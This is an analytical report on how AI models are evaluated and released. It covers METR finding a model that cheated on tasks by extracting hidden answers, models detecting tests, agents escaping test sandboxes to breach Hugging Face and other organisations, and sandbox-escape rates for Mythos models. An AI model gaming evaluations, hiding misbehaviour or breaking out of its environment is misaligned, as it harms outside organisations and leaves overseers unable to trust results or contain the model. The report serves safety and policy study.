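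Tesla's beta release of Full Self-Driving is the closest precedent for releasing an AI system as a test. Tesla called the product unfinished, learned from its use, and widened access in stages. The drivers had chosen to take part, but the pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists around them had not. Tesla also gave the "beta" label to the steering function of Autopilot, its older and simpler system. In 2019, while its driver reached for his phone, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car.

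Tesla could update its cars over the internet, much as an AI company can change a model that runs on its own computers. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving beta could, for example, drive straight from a turn-only lane. The recall was a software update, and the beta stayed on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot. The following April, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part, and it opened an inquiry into whether the December update had worked.

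Tesla told critics that its cars crashed less often per mile with Autopilot on. But people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway, so a proper trial would have compared similar journeys.

### What an AI regulator would approve

Several people have proposed something like the FDA for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems. Later that year he defended "gradual iterative deployment", a phrase the philosopher Moti Mizrahi attacked in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. Mizrahi imagined a drug company telling people to start taking an unsafe drug so that they could "get a feel" for the future. He would require AI companies to prove, in trials with informed volunteers, that their products are safe and effective.

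Mizrahi goes too far in calling gradual release empty as a safety measure, since drug trials also widen exposure gradually. Drug trials differ from a beta release because the subjects have consented and an outsider has seen the plan and can stop the trial. AI companies could adopt those features, but it is harder to say what their trials should measure.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but general-purpose AI models have many uses. Companies have built them into search engines, office software, language lessons and video games, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) points out. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, which narrows the difference, but most people use chatbots without a trained professional overseeing that use.

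A drug trial also has an agreed endpoint, the outcome it measures. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts this with the broad and vague risks of AI. A hospital tool that summarises patients' notes could have an endpoint, such as how often it leaves out an allergy compared with a doctor, but it is difficult to name one for Heron as a whole. Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers have spent decades measuring liver damage from drugs, whereas AI testers must guess which harms to look for. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but nobody tested for a severe enough fall in house prices.

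Karnofsky suggests that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by publishing early versions and improving them. This is sensible when nobody knows the right test, but it leaves open what happens to a model while the practices are being improved.

A regulator would also have to decide which updates to an AI system count as a new product. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, and customers can connect it to new software that makes it more capable. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a revision of a design from the 1960s, which shows that treating a product as a revision can obscure major changes. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA allows a maker to submit a plan of future changes and the tests for each, then make those changes without a new application. This approach would suit routine updates better than an unexpected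 jump in ability.

The comparison with drugs is weakest when it comes to withdrawing open-weight models. A company can stop selling a drug and pharmacies can return their stock, but nobody can collect every copy of a model. Asbestos is a closer parallel, since even a successful ban would have left it in millions of buildings. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone might steal and use a model that failed its tests. They ask whether some training runs should also need approval.

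### Which parts carry over

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), drawing on interviews with 20 experts, proposes requiring approval of the most capable general models before they reach the market, and another check on high-risk uses. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on a new agency, but argues that FDA-style rules best fit finished applications, because it may be impossible to list a general model's possible harms in advance.

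Checks on applications and checks on the model are both useful. A regulator needs to know what a tool is for to judge whether it works, which favours checking applications. But a person who wanted Heron's help with a weapon would not use an approved hospital tool, so only a check on the model itself would catch that danger. That check could cover a short list of severe harms without certifying the model as safe for everything.

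The most useful feature of drug regulation may be the evidence it produces. AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI regulator could likewise agree on a test plan with the developer beforehand and see all the results, so that the developer could not report only the best ones.

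AI Now Institute also finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The histories of asbestos, the 737 MAX and Autopilot suggest that other regulators lose power in the same way once a product is in use. An AI regulator would do well to decide before release what evidence would force a withdrawal, because the company and its customers will have reasons to dispute the evidence by the time it arrives.

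Like Howard, the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the cost of approval could favour large companies, and it suggests lighter rules for small developers with few users. It also proposes funding the regulator partly through compulsory industry fees, but the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA's dependence on such fees gives drug companies leverage over the agency. Taxpayers could fund the regulator instead, though politicians might then cut its budget.

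*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recommends several preparatory steps before an approval regime begins. That order seems right, since a regulator without reliable tests would have little basis for vetoing a model.

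## Pre-deployment evaluation: what the laboratory finds and misses

A rule that makes release depend on evidence needs tests that can supply that evidence. AI developers already run many tests before release, some with outside help. These tests have found serious problems and helped stop at least one release. They have also missed faults that appeared once staff began using a model. In 2026, some tests led to break-ins at organisations that were not involved in the testing.

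### How a developer evaluates a model

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model called Heron and first wants to know what it can do. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For a biology question, a program can compare Heron's answer with the correct one. To test whether Heron can hack, evaluators give it tools and a goal on an isolated network and check whether it reaches the goal.

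These capability tests work best on a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may look less able than it is. A poor score can also result from too little effort by the evaluators. Heron, for example, may fail with an hour of computing time and succeed with ten.

Next, experts try to get harmful help from the model. A virologist might ask Heron about the steps that beginners usually get wrong, and judge whether its advice would help a beginner. OpenAI calls this "subject-matter expert probing" and uses the experts' views to assess the model's abilities and its safeguards.

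If Heron turns out to be good at something dangerous, the developer trains it to refuse requests for that kind of help and adds filters. Testers then attack the protected version. Suppose 20 of their 1,000 disguised requests get through. The developer can fix those 20, but it should use new requests in the next test, because repeating the old ones would show only that those requests are now blocked.

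Evaluators also look for bad behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or doing things outside the assigned task. A developer that finds this might disclose it or postpone the release. Researchers occasionally run trials with human volunteers, but these are slow and expensive. The developer may also bring in external evaluators, who know more about some subjects and may think of attacks that its own staff would not.

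Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides on release. The developer then usually publishes the results in a system card. Because the developer writes the card, readers depend on the developer to include unfavorable findings.

### A simulated attack on a company's network

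The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that the new Anthropic model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI had told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. No earlier model had taken over the network, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher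 limit.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that this version took over the practice network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the result on Cooling Tower points the same way, and AISI concluded that a later version of a model can be noticeably more capable than an earlier one with the same name. A developer that tests one version and releases another a few weeks later may be relying on an out-of-date result.

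The practice networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could therefore say that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but not whether it can attack well-defended ones.

A pre-deployment test of whether a model can carry out an attack is better at showing danger than safety. If the model completes the attack, the test shows that it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the evaluators may have given it too few tokens or poor tools.

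The tests can also become too easy. AISI has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, only six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of those six, even with a tight limit on tokens, so AISI could no longer tell how much harder the tasks could get before the models failed. It plans to add active defences to its practice networks.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

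A model can answer written questions about biology very well and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

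The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know each person's group.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

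Almost nobody in either group succeeded, so the trial is weak evidence that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, and experts they surveyed had forecast 27 and 12 per cent. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this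 analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

More skilled users might have got more out of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Their trial is a real version of the Heron trial, and it ended just as inconclusively.

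The trial was also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during its eight weeks, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. A developer that ran such a trial before every release would have to release models much less often.

An ethics board had approved the trial, and the participants had all given written consent, unlike the public who used the same companies' models that summer.

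### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

The model often scored well without doing the task properly, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating and detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

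| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does what people ask. But cheating on a test may take considerable skill, so counting it as failure can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. The estimate of 11,400 hours is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

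METR's tasks had another weakness. In January, METR (2026) had reported that it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

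OpenAI gave METR the final model, along with a version without safeguards and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of their review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

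OpenAI noticed GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving in internal use and told METR, which took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said it might be more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A conventional test before release cannot show whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior.

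### What the tests leave out

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the settings that evaluators try. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, added that results vary more when evaluators test a whole system instead of a single model, and more again when several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work together.

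Laboratory testing misses faults partly because testers do not behave like the public. Heron's testers might send 5,000 clear questions about medicine, while a real user might type half a sentence, attach a blurred photograph and continue the conversation for three hours. Testers also run too few trials to find rare faults, as the rule of three shows. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

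OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff began using a model trained to work on long tasks, the model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. This supports the developers' claim that some faults appear only in use, but OpenAI found these faults through limited use by its own staff, without a public release.

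A developer can also make its tests resemble real use more closely by replaying old conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) summarises. Before releasing a new model, the company gives it past user requests, with privacy protections, and studies its answers. If Heron gave 30 bad answers to 100,000 old requests, the developer could expect about 300 bad answers per million similar requests after release.

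OpenAI says the method improved its risk estimates for several models in the GPT-5 series, revealed a fault before release, and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. For models that act on a computer, the company simulates the tools so that the test does not affect live systems.

Replaying recorded conversations through a new model should be good at finding common faults in familiar uses, but it is weaker on new uses and on attackers who adapt. A recorded user cannot react when the new model answers differently from the old one. The developer also needs a large store of real conversations, which a new company does not have and an outside evaluator may not be able to see.

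Even with these gaps, an evaluation can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the plan after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back because it needed more time, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). It also said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

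OpenAI evidently takes some test results seriously, since it shelved a flagship product despite the expense. But weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe. In both cases OpenAI decided for itself what to do with the evidence.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Outsiders have often had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They initially spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total after later visits. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

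METR's *Updates* list two longer exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The outsiders found several new weaknesses in both exercises.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the same sort of access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. These evaluators could watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

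The consulting firm Accenture was a questionable first choice. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

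On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, except for limited categories such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly what Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

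METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot show the public all its evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

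OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, on narrower terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that remain internal.
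- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

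Apollo's terms on publication seem fairly strong. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. But it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

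By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a limited trial of the idea. The worry about secrets is legitimate, especially since METR reported two security incidents in 2026. But Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests a company can protect its secrets with a short list of exceptions, without controlling what evaluators investigate. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the companies still decide whether to release a model.

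### Tests that reached other people's systems

Critics who accuse companies of testing on the public usually mean public release. In 2026, several outside organisations became involved in AI tests without any release.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

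Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests dated back to April, so some of the public disclosure came about three months or more after the tests. Tom's Guide reported in the autumn that METR was investigating.

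External evaluators can make the same mistake. In August OpenAI said that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, had set up a test environment incorrectly, which let the models reach the public internet from what should have been an isolated network.

More cases came to light after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro mentions a wave of admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. Infobae reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed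 a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim.

These cases show that making a test more informative can also make it more dangerous. The most informative hacking test uses a highly capable model with its safeguards removed, good tools, and plenty of time, all of which make an escape more dangerous. Developers could run weaker tests, but they would learn less about what the model might do after release.

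A better answer is to extend the burden of proof to the test itself, as the FDA does with drug trials. An AI developer could be required to show that its test network is isolated, that someone is monitoring the test, and that it can stop the test quickly. This should be much easier to prove than the model's safety, because engineers understand networks far better than the inner workings of language models.

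### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

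Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* lists two of the employees' main concerns: reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to earn rewards by getting around the rules, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check most of what they said. But some of their colleagues had already raised related concerns in public. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

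Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic's responsibility begins with training, and that it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

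AI models can misbehave before they are released to the public. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved when only a limited group of staff could use it. METR took internal risks seriously enough to assess AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

But keeping a model internal removes some risks. If Heron could help a novice make a weapon, millions of strangers could not ask it to. The company would have fewer users to monitor, and could switch the model off without disrupting schools or hospitals. Releasing Heron would not remove the internal risks, because the developer would probably keep using it internally. The remark therefore supports controls on internal use much more than it supports release.

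Keeping the best models internal would also leave their benefits and power with a few companies, which is what Howard feared from strict licensing. If a law required proof of safety only at release, a company that could not supply it might use the model internally, where fewer outsiders could examine it. The law would therefore have to require evidence before internal use.

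## Staged release: what limited access has taught

Staged release is an option between keeping a model internal and giving it to everyone. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access, leaves it unchanged or withdraws the model.

Suppose Heron gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, and laboratory tests have missed it. If 1,000 people each hold 100 conversations with Heron, the fault should appear about ten times, and the developer can fix it before expanding access. If the developer had instead released Heron straight to the public, and people held 100 million conversations with it a day, the fault would have appeared about 10,000 times on the first day.

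The choice of group matters as much as its size. A developer worried that its model could help with hacking or weapons will give access to people it trusts, who are the least likely to misuse it. From their use, the developer can learn whether Heron is helpful and how often its safeguards block legitimate work, but little about what criminals would try.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. Each step towards openness reduces the developer's control and makes the system easier for outsiders to study.

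| Level | What outsiders get | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Complete |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | Can pause between stages |
| Hosted | A page or app where they type requests | Can monitor use, change filters and withdraw the model |
| Cloud or API | A connection from their own software | Can also track accounts and limit the number of requests |
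| Downloadable | The model's weights, but not every other component | Can choose who downloads it, but cannot reliably monitor use |
| Fully open | Everything, including the training data | Almost none |

In a staged release, a developer can move through the other levels over time, for example by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later. The developer can also restrict a hosted, cloud or downloadable model to approved users. This works best when the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can close the account of a user who shares a password. Someone who has downloaded the weights can pass them to a friend without needing an account.

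A closed release leaves more power with the developer, which decides who may study the system and what they can see. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed releases since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned between releases.

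OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to GPT-2 for research. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the model continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. About 66 per cent found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible. The two larger versions scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million version did from the 774-million one. This was useful evidence for the last release, because it suggested that the largest version would add fairly little credibility.

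The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model picked up each ideology fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made the model's text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

OpenAI's simple detector was 88 per cent accurate at telling the smallest version's text from human writing, but only 74 per cent accurate with the largest version's. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. By November, OpenAI had built a better detector that was about 95 per cent accurate.

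Even a detector that is 95 per cent accurate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags when few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, of which a machine wrote 100, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 4,995 written by people, so about 98 per cent of the flagged posts would be human-written. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely on other clues as well, such as how quickly an account posts.

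OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI concluded that the threat from such people was less immediate than it had thought. It could not draw the same conclusion about governments or sophisticated criminals, because they do not plan their work on public forums.

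OpenAI based the final release on several considerations rather than a single result: the lack of visible misuse, the benefits people had found and its partners' research. It also recognised that withholding the model would achieve less over time, because others could copy it. Two researchers at Brown University had published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

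Some AI researchers thought from the start that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. The results partly support her. OpenAI itself attributed the talk of misuse on the forums to the media attention that followed its announcement, so the warning may have caused some of the interest in misuse that it was meant to prevent.

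But OpenAI could not have known this in February. The quiet forums also do not prove that an immediate release would have been harmless, because the full version was unavailable for most of the time that OpenAI was watching.

Critics also argued that withholding a model leaves defenders without it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar model called GROVER, argued that a text generator is the best tool for detecting its own output. OpenAI's better detector weakens that argument because it was a different kind of model that does not generate text.

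### Claude Mythos Preview: 50 organisations, then 200

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, to a widening group of users. On 7 April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software to help them find and fix security flaws. The roughly 50 initial partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

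Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. They also learned that the slow part was now the work people still had to do after a flaw was found: checking it, telling the software's maintainers, writing a repair and getting users to install it. Anthropic therefore decided to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

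On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It chose more from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Several weeks of work with the partners, the software industry and the US government prompted the expansion. Anthropic did not name a result that the first group had to achieve.

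Outsiders cannot check much of what the partners learned, so the public has to take the early results largely on trust. The delay in publishing details is reasonable. Anthropic explained in an earlier update that describing the findings in full would put people at risk, since attackers could use any flaw that users had not yet patched.

In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it would need highly robust safeguards against misuse before releasing this level of capability to everyone, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. One week later it launched two Mythos-class models after developing safeguards for them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, but it had not said what test they would have to pass, so only Anthropic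 could judge when it had met the condition.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

The two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government soon suspended access to both. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that Fable 5 was still restricted. Anthropic kept pairing a Fable model with a Mythos model for versions 5.1 and 5.2.

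Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the November release, in which Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and a less capable Claude model answers those requests. Organisations that want Mythos can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

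Anthropic has widened this group in several steps. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, and announced plans for a larger verification programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The new programme opened on 6 October with three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved to one called Specialized Access (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

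Public use of Fable also helps show how often its filters block legitimate requests. In early testing across its own products, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. We can't confirm that from the number of blocks alone. If the old filters blocked 1,000 requests and the new ones block 450, the other 550 may have come from honest programmers or from attackers. Anthropic would need to show that deliberate attacks succeed no more often than before.

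Vetting users does not stop the model itself from misbehaving. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. So trusted defenders received a model, Mythos 5, that was much more likely to break out in this test than Mythos 5.2.

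The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### GPT-6 Astra: a general release with restricted functions

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

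OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra then refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

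These results came from laboratory tests, so OpenAI learned more from the delay than it could have from the early stages of the release. The model did not refuse 85 in every 1,000 such requests, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch those.

OpenAI then staged the release in two ways. The default version of Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests, went first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and OpenAI planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got Astra's full hacking abilities, and approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme were to follow.

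OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to security, and planned to adjust them. Ordinary users are well placed to reveal this kind of fault. OpenAI did not publish how many interruptions would be too many, or what result from the alpha testers would lead it to begin the next stage.

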